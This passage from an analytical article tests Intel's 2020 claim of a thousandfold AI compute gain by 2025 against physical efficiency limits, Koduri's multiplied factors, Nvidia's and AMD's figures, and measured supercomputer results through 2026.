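Another solution is to keep all the data in SRAM on the processor. The AI chip maker Groq fits hundreds of megabytes of SRAM on a chip, with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, with tens of gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth measured in petabytes per second. These designs avoid the bandwidth problem, but large AI models don't fit on one chip, so customers need many. Both companies later added external DRAM. Since SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, newer manufacturing processes won't add much capacity.

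### How much efficiency is left

If performance at constant power depends on the energy per operation, physics ultimately limits it. Under Landauer's principle, the best-known limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Each switch in an H100 uses 48 attojoules, roughly 17,000 times as much.

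No ordinary chip can use all of that room. A transistor that stored a bit with so little energy would keep losing the bit to random thermal motion, so reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times more energy. An arithmetic operation also needs many switches, and each switch has to charge a wire.

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate a limit that includes these costs. They add the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

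energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They consider operations on 4-bit numbers, because these need the least energy, and assume one wire per switch. They use a range for each quantity, since nobody knows the best values a future chip could reach.

| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Basis for the range |
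|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Theory, with a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | About 2 today |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

Ho and colleagues then drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, they divide by 16, because a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times the circuitry of a 4-bit one. This puts the limit at about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

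The estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a thousandfold improvement in efficiency is possible is roughly one in six.

Several of the assumptions are optimistic, as they should be in an upper limit. The model includes the short wires inside the arithmetic unit but leaves out the longer ones to memory, although fetching data is already one of the largest uses of energy. Its shortest wire lengths are based on a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometres, while the 2022 roadmap's forecast for 2037 is 38 nanometres.

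The same formula gives an efficiency only about 11 times that of the H100, assuming that roadmap's gate pitch and 0.6 volts, today's capacitance and 300 switches per operation. With 30 switches, the efficiency would be about 110 times the H100's, and with 3,000 it would barely exceed the H100's. Almost all the energy in this calculation goes into the wires, so a better transistor would do little to raise the efficiency unless it also allowed a lower voltage or shorter wires.

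How close the estimated limit comes to a thousandfold improvement at constant power depends on the starting chip and the number format. The H100 came out two years after Koduri's talk. Nvidia's V100, an older chip still in wide use in 2020, performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 300 watts, according to Shalf's slides. The central estimate allows an improvement of about 700x over the V100. To achieve a thousandfold improvement in five years, Intel would have had to go from an ordinary chip of 2020 to somewhat beyond the likely limit of the technology by 2025. At the recent pace of a doubling every two years, even the 207-fold improvement over the H100 would take about 15 years.

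The limit is much looser if a chip maker compares 4-bit operations on the new chip with 16-bit operations on the old one. The central estimate then allows about 3,300 times the H100's rate per watt. Physics doesn't rule out a thousandfold claim on this basis, but a factor of 16 in that claim comes from using shorter numbers.

These estimates apply only to today's type of CMOS chip. Ho and colleagues exclude analog computing, light-based connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute in memory. They also assume that a chip turns the stored energy into heat every time it switches. Reversible circuits could in principle recover most of that energy and so avoid Landauer's limit, but they would require a fundamental redesign.

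In 2020, Shalf named one attojoule per operation as a long-term goal, a millionth of what he said devices used then. The central estimate for CMOS is about 210 attojoules for a 4-bit operation, so his goal would almost certainly require a different technology. He saw no candidate ready in the laboratory, and new kinds of transistor have historically taken about ten years to move from the laboratory to mainstream production.

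## Where was the rest of the thousandfold to come from?

Even the full 48-fold gain in density would have left a factor of about 21 to find. Intel's answer was to multiply several smaller gains from different fields of engineering, and Nvidia has explained a real thousandfold gain in the same way. The method itself is sound, although not all gains can be multiplied. If a new chip does twice as many operations per second and better software halves the number of operations in a task, the gains do multiply, and the task finishes in a quarter of the time.

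### Five factors of four

In *Intel Is Jolting*, Orban reports a talk in which Koduri explained how AI systems could become a thousand times more powerful by 2025. Intel and its partners would improve each of five areas fourfold: memory, interconnect (the links between chips), architecture, software and packaging.

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁵ = 1,024

Orban describes the event only as a conference on the future of electronics manufacturing. It may have been Samsung's online forum for chip designers, which was held on 28 October 2020, according to Amkor's *Samsung SAFE™ Forum* (2020). TechPowerUp's *Raja Koduri to Present at Samsung Foundry Forum amid Intel's Outsourcing Efforts* (2020) lists the title of Koduri's talk there as "1000X More Compute for AI by 2025".

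Intel's slides for its August 2021 Architecture Day open with a similar list. Intel (2021) equates "1000x by 2025" with "(Moore's Law)⁵" and names five areas: process and packaging, interconnect, memory, software and architecture. The slides give no number for any area, but Orban's factor of four fits. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, gives a factor of four in four years, and five factors of four multiply to 1,024. Koduri (2021) used the same formula for a thousandfold boost in four years in an editorial for the event, *Intel Advances Architecture for Data Center, HPC-AI and Client Computing*. But he called the thousandfold figure a potential "need", which is weaker than the claim on the slides.

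The equal factors look more like a target divided evenly than five separate estimates. It would be a strange coincidence if five such different fields could all improve by the same factor in the same four years. Intel already grouped its work under six "pillars", and the list is those six minus security.

A product of five factors is also very sensitive to shortfalls in any of them. If every area had improved threefold instead of fourfold, the total would have been 243, less than a quarter of the target. If four areas had reached their goal and the fifth had not improved at all, it would have been 256. If each area had an 80% chance of improving fourfold on time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

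### When gains multiply

Multiplying gains is valid only if they are independent, apply to the same workload and arrive by the same date. Projecting the product of past gains into the future also requires the gains to be repeatable.

Independence is the hardest condition for the list of five to meet, because faster memory and interconnect speed up different parts of a program than faster arithmetic does. For example, a program might take 100 seconds, with 40 spent calculating, 30 waiting for memory and 30 waiting for data from other chips. The table shows how fourfold gains would affect its running time.

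| What improves fourfold | Calculating | Waiting for memory | Waiting for other chips | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 s | 30 s | 30 s | 100 s | 1x |
| Process, memory and interconnect | 10 s | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 25 s | 4x |
| Architecture and software too, for calculation only | 0.6 s | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 15.6 s | 6.4x |
| The same, but software also cuts data traffic fourfold | 0.6 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 4.4 s | 23x |

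The gains from process, architecture and software multiply in this program because all three shorten the same 40 seconds of calculation. The gains from memory and interconnect don't multiply with those or with each other. Five fourfold gains therefore make the program only 6 to 23 times as fast. For it to run 1,024 times as fast, all five gains would have to apply to its entire running time.

The gain from architecture depends heavily on the workload. Intel's 2021 slides describe a processor core that runs a broad set of ordinary programs about 19% faster than its predecessor at the same clock speed. The data-centre version of the core also has new instructions for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers, which raise the number of operations per clock cycle from 256 to 2,048, an eightfold gain. Multiplying that eightfold gain by a software gain measured on a different kind of program would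 not give a valid total.

New instructions also take time to have an effect, because software has to start using them. Koduri said at the 2020 keynote that broad adoption takes three to five years, according to Cutress's notes. The Next Platform adds that adoption is faster in supercomputing, games and AI. Even so, most ordinary software would not have used new instructions from a 2022 chip until 2025 at the earliest.

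### Intel's zettascale plan

In October 2021, Intel's chief executive Pat Gelsinger told reporters that the company would build a zettaflop supercomputer in 2027. The Next Platform quotes him as saying "1,000X in five years? That's pretty phenomenal." The following month, Koduri met Patrick Kennedy of the technology site ServeTheHome in a bar during a supercomputing conference and wrote the plan on a notepad. ServeTheHome's *Raja's Chip Notes Lay Out Intel's Path to Zettascale* explains the four factors.

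| Factor | Gain | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 16x | More arithmetic per chip and per watt |
| Power and thermals | 2x | Much lower voltages and better cooling |
| Data movement | 3x | Closer integration of the parts, and links that use light |
| Process | 5x | New manufacturing processes and processors made of several dies |

The product is 480. The starting point was Aurora, a supercomputer that Intel was building for Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, with a peak of at least 2 exaflops. Multiplying 2 exaflops by 480 gives 960 exaflops, or roughly a zettaflop. The new machine would draw about as much power as Aurora, around 50 megawatts, and use 64-bit arithmetic. Koduri's date was 2026 or 2027, and Kennedy suggested adding 2028 to leave some margin.

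This plan was much easier to test than the thousandfold claim of 2020, because it had a baseline, a number format, a power limit and a date. It was also very ambitious. The Next Platform calculated that a zettaflop machine built from Aurora's own parts would need 22 million GPUs and 24.7 gigawatts. Even if Intel doubled the computing density of its processors every year for five years without raising the power of each node (one of the machine's individual computers), the machine would still need 772 megawatts, about 15 times the 50 megawatts in Koduri's plan.

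The plan can also be compared with the physical limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for the efficiency of CMOS chips. They divide by 16 to convert 4-bit operations into 16-bit ones. Dividing by 16 again for 64-bit arithmetic puts their central estimate at about 18 teraflops per watt. A 960-exaflop machine running on 50 megawatts would need 19. Intel's whole machine, including its memory and network, would therefore have had to be about as efficient in 2027 as the arithmetic circuits of an ideal chip. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and it excludes optical links, which Intel planned to adopt. Koduri told Cutress that the project needed "different physics or more physics".

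The factor of five for process is also hard to reconcile with what Intel expected from its own processes. In *Intel Lays Out Path to Zettascale* (Sieslack), Jeff McVeigh of Intel gives the expected gains in transistor performance per watt as 10 to 15% for the Intel 7 process, about 18% from Intel 4 to Intel 3, and up to 15% from Intel 3 to Intel 20A. At 18% a step, a fivefold gain takes almost ten steps. Koduri's figure also included the benefits of combining several dies in one package, but these come largely from moving data a shorter distance, and data movement already had its own factor of three.

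A reader commenting on Kennedy's article made the same objection about power, arguing that if the machine's total power stays the same, "power and thermals" can only mean better processes or better architecture, which are already on the list. The reader expected about 16x in total. Cutress asked Koduri about the overlap, and Koduri answered that some of the factors could improve by more than he had stated. His example was power delivery. Each processor in a supercomputer has its own circuits for converting the supply to the low voltage a chip needs, and every conversion wastes energy. Sending power at a higher voltage needs less current and so loses less energy in the wiring. Merging many components into one larger "unit of compute" would remove some of the conversions.

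Koduri's answer is fair but incomplete. Better power delivery saves energy that no improvement to the transistors would save, but it can double efficiency only if half of the machine's power is now lost before it reaches the chips and Intel eliminates the entire loss. If a fifth is lost, the maximum gain is 1.25x. Koduri also doesn't address the overlap between process and data movement.

Data movement and architecture raise the same difficulty for energy as the 100-second program did for time. Suppose moving data takes 80% of a machine's energy and arithmetic takes 20%. Cutting the energy for data movement sixfold would make the whole machine three times as efficient, as the plan requires. Making arithmetic 16 times as efficient as well would bring the total gain to about 7x, well short of the 48x (3 × 16) implied by the list. To get 48x, Intel would have to cut the energy for data movement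 by a factor of 96. The two factors multiply only if the new architecture reduces data movement as much as it reduces the energy for arithmetic, and then it is unclear what the separate factor of three is for.

The table shows how much depends on the overlaps.

| Assumption | Gain | Resulting machine |
|---|---|---|
| All four factors are independent | 480x | 960 exaflops |
| Process already includes power and thermals | 240x | 480 exaflops |
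| Process and architecture include the other two | 80x | 160 exaflops |
| Koduri's estimate for existing system designs | 10x to 30x | 20 to 60 exaflops |

The last row comes from the interview with Cutress, who pointed out that the historical trend in supercomputers would reach only about 10 exaflops by 2027. Koduri conceded that with current supercomputer designs, the most ambitious improvement was around 10x, or perhaps 20x to 30x with every available technology combined. The remaining factor of 16 to 48 would have to come from redesigning the whole system, and he declined to give details.

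He told Kennedy that Intel could see how to develop much of the technology, but that some of it had not been invented yet. He also said that the architecture could go well beyond 16x, but only by specializing the processor for LINPACK, the 64-bit test used to rank supercomputers. Many other programs would then have gained much less.

The schedule looks worst beside another remark Koduri made to Cutress, that the technologies in the first exascale machines went back more than ten years. Intel was allowing about half that time for a comparable leap, with some of the inventions still to come. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Puts Hopes on Packaging, Memory on Logic, Optical Comms* reports that Intel's rival AMD expected a zettaflop machine in about a decade. By AMD's figures, supercomputer performance doubles every 1.2 years, and at that pace a 480-fold gain takes almost eleven years.

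### Nvidia's thousandfold gain in ten years

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, used the same kind of multiplication to explain a past gain. In a talk at Hot Chips in 2023, he said that a single Nvidia GPU had become a thousand times faster at inference (running a trained AI model) over the previous decade. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on Nvidia's own blog, lists his four factors.

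| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x |
| Sparsity | 2x |
| Manufacturing process, from 28nm to 5nm | 2.5x |

These factors multiply to exactly 1,000, so Dally presumably rounded them. Overlaps matter less here than in Intel's plans because he started from a total and divided it up. If two factors overlap, he has given one too much credit and the other too little, but the total is unchanged, whereas an overlap in a plan makes the total too large.

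The factor of 16 for number formats is plausible. A multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so one for 8-bit numbers needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of one for 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's 2023 GPUs used a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and a model that needs 16 bits for much of its work gains less. Going from 8 bits to 4 would give another factor of four by the same rule, but would leave few bits to remove.

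Complex instructions save energy by spreading the fixed energy needed to fetch and interpret an instruction over more arithmetic. Suppose fetching and interpreting takes 20 times as much energy as one multiplication. An instruction that does a single multiplication then uses 21 units of energy, while one that does a hundred uses 120, or 1.2 per multiplication, an improvement of about 17x. Even an instruction that did a million multiplications could save only another 0.2 units on each. Dally said that GPUs had become as efficient as chips dedicated to a single task, which suggests that Nvidia has already achieved most of this gain.

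Sparsity means that many of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are zero. If the zeros follow a regular pattern, the chip can skip them and do half the multiplications. This factor of two applies only to models that someone has modified to have such a pattern. According to Merritt, the modification doesn't compromise accuracy, but a customer who runs an ordinary model gets a 500-fold improvement instead of a thousandfold one.

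Ten years of progress in manufacturing, from 28nm to 5nm, contributed only 2.5x, the second-smallest factor and less than 10% a year. Five steps of 20% would give the same result, which agrees quite well with the gains McVeigh expected from Intel's processes. Intel's zettascale plan assumed a factor twice as large in little more than half the time.

Still, 2.5x probably understates what manufacturing did for Nvidia. Intel's move from 14nm to 10nm alone raised density 2.7-fold, and going from 28nm to 5nm takes several such moves. Dally's factor must therefore describe mainly how much faster or more efficient the transistors became. Nvidia also got many more transistors, which it needed for the circuits that carry out the complex instructions. Far fewer of those circuits would have fit on a chip made with an old process, so part of the 12.5x is also due to manufacturing.

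Some of the growth per GPU came from using more power. The H100 draws more than twice as much as the V100, which came out five years earlier, but Dally's list has no separate entry for power.

A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling every year, which gives about 32x in five years. So even if Nvidia could repeat its best decade, it would fall far short of a thousandfold gain in five years. It probably can't repeat that decade with the same four factors. If the next decade brought 4x from shorter numbers, 1.2x from instructions, 2x from sparsity and 2.5x from manufacturing, the total would be 24x. Dally expects the pace to continue anyway, and NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons* describes some of the new sources he has in mind, such as arithmetic with logarithms, skipping more of the zeros in a model and moving less data. These are reasonable research directions, but he didn't estimate how much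 each would contribute.

### What better software can add

Software can produce far larger gains than any of the hardware factors, sometimes without a new chip. The 62,806-fold speedup in Koduri's 2020 keynote comes from *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020). Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues achieved it by rewriting, step by step, a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers, and they ran every version on the same 18-core computer.

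| Version of the program | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|
| Python | 1x |
| Java | 11x |
| C, a language closer to the hardware | 47x |
| Work divided among all the cores | 366x |
| Work divided into blocks that fit into the cache | 6,727x |
| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 23,224x |
| Programmer chooses those instructions by hand | 62,806x |

The first version took about seven hours and the last less than half a second. Each step used a part of the computer that the program had been wasting, such as idle cores or the cache. The final version ran at about 40% of the machine's peak performance, so further tuning of the same calculation could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

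AI programs start near the bottom of this table. Most people write them in Python, but the Python code only calls libraries in which specialists have already tuned matrix multiplication for each kind of chip. Taking questions after his keynote, Koduri said that the innermost loops of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used AI toolkits, had become phenomenally faster in the previous few years, and that as engineers removed each bottleneck, another appeared elsewhere. Intel's 285-fold improvement in image classification between 2017 and 2019 was evidently part of this process, and nobody can get it a second time from the same code.

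The factor of four for software in Orban's list is therefore modest for a neglected program but very demanding for a tuned one. AI code that already ran at 40% of a chip's peak would have to reach 160%, which is impossible on the same chip. The code might gain a factor of four on a new chip if it initially ran at only 10% of that chip's peak. But if the factor for architecture already counts the new chip's full peak performance, multiplying it by the software gain would count the same improvement twice, because the software would only be recovering performance it had failed to use.

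Programmers can get past the limit by finding a method that needs fewer operations. A program that produces the same answer with a quarter of the arithmetic runs four times as fast at the same percentage of peak, and this gain multiplies with the gain from faster hardware as long as the new method suits the chip. Sparsity is an example, and Dally credits it with a factor of two. It required both models with some weights set to zero and a GPU that could skip the zeros.

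## How much did hardware improve in the five years after the claim?

Between 2020 and 2025, Nvidia's leading AI chip became about seven times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and the world's fastest supercomputer became about four times as fast on its standard test. Companies also published much larger gains for the same period, such as AMD's 38-fold improvement in energy efficiency. These larger figures depend heavily on shorter number formats and the choice of starting point.

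### Nvidia's A100, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, three months before Koduri's keynote, so it is a fair starting point. Its peak is 312 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The Blackwell-generation B200 is about seven times as fast in the same format. Part of that gain comes from extra silicon, since the B200 has two large compute dies and the A100 has one. The gain per die is about 3.5x.

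Blackwell can also calculate in FP4, which the A100 can't. NVIDIA gives Blackwell's FP4 peak as 10 petaflops, 32 times the A100's 16-bit peak. Rubin, the 2026 generation, has an FP4 peak of 35 petaflops for training and up to 50 for inference, or 112 and 160 times the A100's 16-bit peak. The inference figure is less certain than the training figure because it depends on new circuits that compress data as the chip works.

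Epoch AI's correction multiplies the peak rate by the number of bits, which reduces the gain over the A100 to 8x for Blackwell and 28x for Rubin in training. A 28-fold gain in six years is still a doubling every 15 months, much faster than the usual trend. But that gain applies only to 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia has concentrated its effort. The table gives peak rates in teraflops, and the FP64 and FP32 rates are for the chips' general-purpose circuits.

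| Arithmetic | Hopper (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Blackwell to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 40 | 33 | 0.8x |
| FP32 | 67 | 80 | 130 | 1.6x |
| FP4, training | Not supported | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5x |
| FP4, inference | Not supported | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5x |

Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times Blackwell's 208 billion. The FP32 rate rose by the same factor, the FP4 rate rose at least twice as much, and the FP64 rate fell. For scientific programs that need ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, Rubin's peak rate is slightly lower than that of the Hopper generation four years earlier.

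Nvidia can partly compensate in matrix multiplication by making several passes through the circuits for shorter numbers to reach 64-bit accuracy. This gives Rubin an effective 200 teraflops, compared with 67 for Hopper. Nvidia also projects that eight simulation programs will run faster on Rubin than on Hopper, with the largest speedup a little over threefold. It attributes these gains to the design of the chip and the system around it, since the FP64 circuits are no faster.

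The gains per watt are smaller because the newer chips draw more power. Shalf lists the A100 at 250 watts, which is the rating of the plug-in card. The version for AI servers draws 400 watts, and the B200 draws about 1,000. The B200 does about 2.8 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the 400-watt A100. Switching to FP4 roughly quadruples this gain, to 11x.

### The fastest and most efficient supercomputers

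All these figures for Nvidia's chips are peaks or projections, but measured results are available for supercomputers. Twice a year, the TOP500 list ranks machines by their speed on LINPACK, which solves a large system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The Green500 ranks the same machines by LINPACK operations per watt. A third ranking uses the HPCG test, in which processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

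| Best result | November 2020 | November 2025 | 2026 | Gain in five years | Gain by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK, petaflops | 442 | 1,809 | 2,198 | 4.1x | 5.0x |
| Green500, gigaflops per watt | 26.2 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 2.8x | 2.8x |
| HPCG, petaflops | 16.0 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 1.1x | 1.4x |

TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) lists Japan's Fugaku as the LINPACK leader. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, in first place. El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku. Both machines draw just under 30 megawatts, so the speedup came from a fourfold gain in efficiency.

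The next record came from a larger machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, which took first place in TOP500's *June 2026* list (2026). It is 22% faster than El Capitan but draws 42% more power. It was still first that November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

The Green500 comparison is useful because machines with Nvidia chips lead in both years. The leader in TOP500's *November 2020* (2020) was built from A100s. Five years later, TOP500 ranked KAIROS first, a small French machine with Nvidia's Hopper-generation GH200 chips. It draws only 46 kilowatts, about as much as 50 B200s would. Measured 64-bit efficiency rose 2.8x between the two machines, which happens to match the gain estimated for the B200's 16-bit peak.

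On HPCG, El Capitan is only 9% faster than Fugaku, which scored 16 petaflops in TOP500's *HPCG* (2020). This comparison is unfavorable to El Capitan because Fugaku has unusually fast memory for its computing power. El Capitan is 5.9 times as fast as the 2020 runner-up, the American machine Summit, which scored 2.93 petaflops. Still, a program limited by memory on Fugaku, the best machine of 2020, would run little faster on El Capitan, the best machine of 2025.

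The lists probably understate what the newest hardware could do. Only 27 machines were new to the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's organisers blame the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to get. But a supercomputer built from Rubin chips might not do much better on 64-bit programs unless most of their work was matrix multiplication.

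The combined speed of all 500 machines has grown faster than the record. It rose eightfold in six years, from 2.43 exaflops in TOP500's *November 2020* (2020) to 19.57 exaflops. That is equivalent to 5.7x in five years, or doubling every two years. Shalf's slides show growth falling from a thousandfold every 11 years to less than fivefold. Growth in the combined speed has also slowed severely, but by less than that. At its pace since 2020, the total would grow about 46-fold in 11 years.

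The record speed on LINPACK passed a teraflop in 1997, a petaflop in 2008 and an exaflop in 2022. These thousandfold gains took 11 and 14 years, and each record-holder usually cost more and drew more power than the last. If the record keeps growing as it has since 2020, the first zettaflop machine will arrive around 2050.

### One machine, three speeds

Supercomputers can also run much faster with smaller number formats. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists its speed as 317 petaflops in FP64, 20 exaflops in FP8 and 40 exaflops in FP4. Going from 64 bits to 4 multiplies its speed by 126.

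Fugaku, the 2020 record-holder, has a peak of 537 petaflops in FP64, which is faster than Lux in FP64. But comparing Fugaku's FP64 peak with Lux's FP4 peak would give a 74-fold improvement in six years.

Real calculations rarely get the full benefit of shorter numbers. The HPL-MxP test solves the same kind of equations as LINPACK but does most of the work in shorter formats. LineShine is 3.6 times as fast on it as on LINPACK. Machines with GPUs usually gain more than LineShine, which has only general-purpose processors. Because HPL-MxP still requires an accurate answer, it is a better guide for scientists than peak FP4 speed.

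### AMD's 38-fold improvement

AMD set out to make its servers for AI training and scientific computing 30 times as energy-efficient between 2020 and 2025. In June 2025, AMD (2025) reported a 38-fold improvement. That is more than ten times the improvement at the top of the Green500 over the same period, so AMD's method is worth examining.

AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* explains the calculation. The unit is a server with four GPUs, their host processor and memory. AMD takes the speed at which it multiplies large matrices and divides by its rated power, adjusted for idle time and for the electricity the data centre uses on things such as cooling. It does this once for scientific computing, in 64-bit arithmetic, and once for AI training, in what it calls "lower precision". It then combines the two gains, weighting each by the electricity that such servers were expected to use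 in 2025:

overall gain = (4.49 × scientific gain + 29.79 × AI gain) ÷ 34.28

The weights are in terawatt-hours, and AI accounts for 87% of the total, so readers can infer very little about scientific computing from the result. If scientific efficiency had risen only fivefold, a 43-fold gain in AI would still have produced AMD's overall figure.

The formula also averages the efficiency gains rather than adding up the energy still used. In that example, doing the same work in 2025 would take 4.49 ÷ 5 terawatt-hours for science and 29.79 ÷ 43 for AI, about 1.6 in total. That is about 22 times less than the original 34.28, whereas the formula gives 38 times less. AMD describes its gain as a 97% cut in energy per computation, but in this example the cut would be about 95%.

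The starting point matters more. AMD's results for each year are as follows.

| Year | GPU in the server | Efficiency relative to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MI50 | 1 |
| 2021 | MI100 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | MI250 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | MI300A | 13.5 |
| 2024 | MI300X | 28.3 |
| 2025 | MI355X | 37.9 |

The MI50 dates from 2018, and AMD paired it with a first-generation server processor from 2017. The MI100 went on sale in November 2020, so it could reasonably have been the baseline instead. It was AMD's first GPU with circuits built for multiplying matrices, which helps explain the large jump in the first year. Nvidia's chips had included such circuits since 2017. Measured from the MI100, the gain to 2025 is 9.7x.

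AMD doesn't name the number format behind its AI results. If it switched from 16 bits to 8, the shorter format would account for a factor of about two. The AI gain in the same format would then be roughly 20x from the MI50 and 5x from the MI100. The 5x gain is close to what the rest of the industry achieved.

AMD's next goal is a 20-fold gain in efficiency from 2024 to 2030, equivalent to about 12x in five years. The goal covers whole racks of servers, including their storage and network. AMD states that its method assumes AI models will keep moving to shorter number formats. By mid-2026, AMD estimated that it had reached 4x, ahead of its 3x target for that date. StorageReview's *AMD AI Energy Efficiency Up 4x Since 2024* points out that this estimate combines measurements with modelled figures for products whose final performance was not yet known.

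To illustrate the goal, the company also says that a typical AI model that needs more than 275 racks to train today will need less than one in 2030. By AMD's own figures, the electricity for training falls 20x, from about 7 gigawatt-hours to 350 megawatt-hours. The number of racks falls much further partly because a 2030 rack would draw about 14 times as much power as one of today's.

### What became of Intel's programme

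Koduri told Cutress in 2022 that Intel would reach a zettaflop in three phases. In the first, in 2022 and 2023, it would improve its exascale hardware with new processors and GPUs. In the second, in 2024 and 2025, it would combine the two in a product called Falcon Shores and introduce optical links code-named LightBringer. In the third, it would build the zettaflop machine.

The GPU for the first phase was Ponte Vecchio. David Blythe, Intel's chief GPU architect, presented it at Hot Chips in 2021 and promised a "500X increase in compute performance" in his slides. The baseline was presumably Intel's earlier graphics circuits, which were small and built into ordinary PC processors. Any large GPU would far outperform those, so the increase is weak evidence of progress in the technology.

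Aurora, the supercomputer Intel built from these GPUs, is a better test. The table compares it with other large machines on the June 2026 list.

| Machine | LINPACK, petaflops | Share of peak | Power, megawatts | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 80% | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 64% | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 66% | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 51% | 38.7 | 26 |

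Intel had promised that Aurora's peak would exceed 2 exaflops. It is 1.98, and Aurora reaches only about half of that on LINPACK. Aurora is also less than half as efficient as Frontier, which uses AMD GPUs from 2021. Its efficiency of 26 gigaflops per watt is almost the same as that of the A100 machine that led the Green500 in November 2020. That machine was far smaller, and large machines lose some efficiency to their networks, but Intel's hardware was clearly not ahead.

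Aurora does better with lower-precision numbers. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) reports that Aurora reached 11.6 exaflops on HPL-MxP, more than 11 times its LINPACK speed and well above LineShine's 7.9.

The second phase never reached customers. Intel announced in January 2025 that it would use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip. In November 2026, Aurora was still the only machine in the TOP500's top ten with Intel GPUs.

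The zettaflop machine planned for 2027 would have to be 455 times as fast as the fastest supercomputer in late 2026. Even the 10 exaflops that the historical trend implied for 2027 now look out of reach. Power is just as large an obstacle. A zettaflop machine as efficient as KAIROS would need 13.6 gigawatts, about 270 times the 50 megawatts in Koduri's plan.

### How far each measure fell short

The table compares the gains with the promised thousandfold improvement. Epoch AI's figures are its long-run trends compounded over five years, and the others compare particular products or machines. The last column gives the further improvement needed to reach a thousandfold.

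| Measure | Gain in about five years | Factor still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density of logic, from Intel's 10nm process | 2.4x to 3.1x | 320 to 420 |
| Nvidia GPU, 16-bit peak | 7x | 140 |
| Nvidia GPU, 16-bit peak per watt | 2.8x | 360 |
| Nvidia GPU, from 16-bit peak to FP4 peak | 32x | 31 |
| Nvidia GPU, the same per watt | 11x | 90 |
| Epoch AI's trend, operations per second per chip | 4.5x | 220 |
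| Epoch AI's trend, per dollar | 5.2x | 190 |
| Epoch AI's trend, per watt | 3.2x | 310 |
| Fastest supercomputer on LINPACK | 4.1x | 240 |
| Most efficient supercomputer | 2.8x | 360 |
| Fastest supercomputer on HPCG | 1.1x | 920 |
| AMD servers, by AMD's own method | 38x | 26 |

With the number format held constant, no Nvidia chip or record supercomputer in the table improved by more than 7x. The two largest gains, one from changing the format and the other from AMD's favourable baseline, are both well below 50x.

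Koduri's claim holds up much better if it is read as his own slides suggest, with data centres growing from exaflops to zettaflops by 2025 in an unspecified number format and using far more power. When AMD announced its 38x result, it also announced that Oracle would offer "zettascale AI clusters" with up to 131,072 MI355X GPUs. Judging by Lux, each of these GPUs does about 10 petaflops in FP4, so a full cluster would have a peak of 1.3 zettaflops. In FP64, its peak would be only about 10 exaflops.

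An exaflop of 16-bit arithmetic took about 3,200 A100s in 2020. Oracle's largest cluster has 41 times as many GPUs. Each is about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and FP4 is four times as fast again:

41 × 8 × 4 ≈ 1,300

By late 2026, data centres no longer had to be measured in FP4 to reach the scale on Koduri's slide. According to ITPro, Epoch AI put the two largest AI data centres at a combined 2.1 million H100 equivalents, which is about 2 zettaflops of peak 16-bit arithmetic. On this stricter count, data centres reached that scale about a year late, mainly because their owners bought far more chips than anyone had put in one place in 2020.

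## What is being compared in newer thousandfold claims?

Extra hardware also explains much of the gain in the thousandfold claims that companies have made since then. In January 2026, AMD (2026) said that its MI500 GPUs, due in 2027, were on track to deliver up to 1,000 times the AI performance of its MI300X from 2023, four years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps Instinct MI500 boasting 1,000X more performance versus MI300X* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, making the same claim on stage, and notes that AMD did not define exactly what it was comparing.

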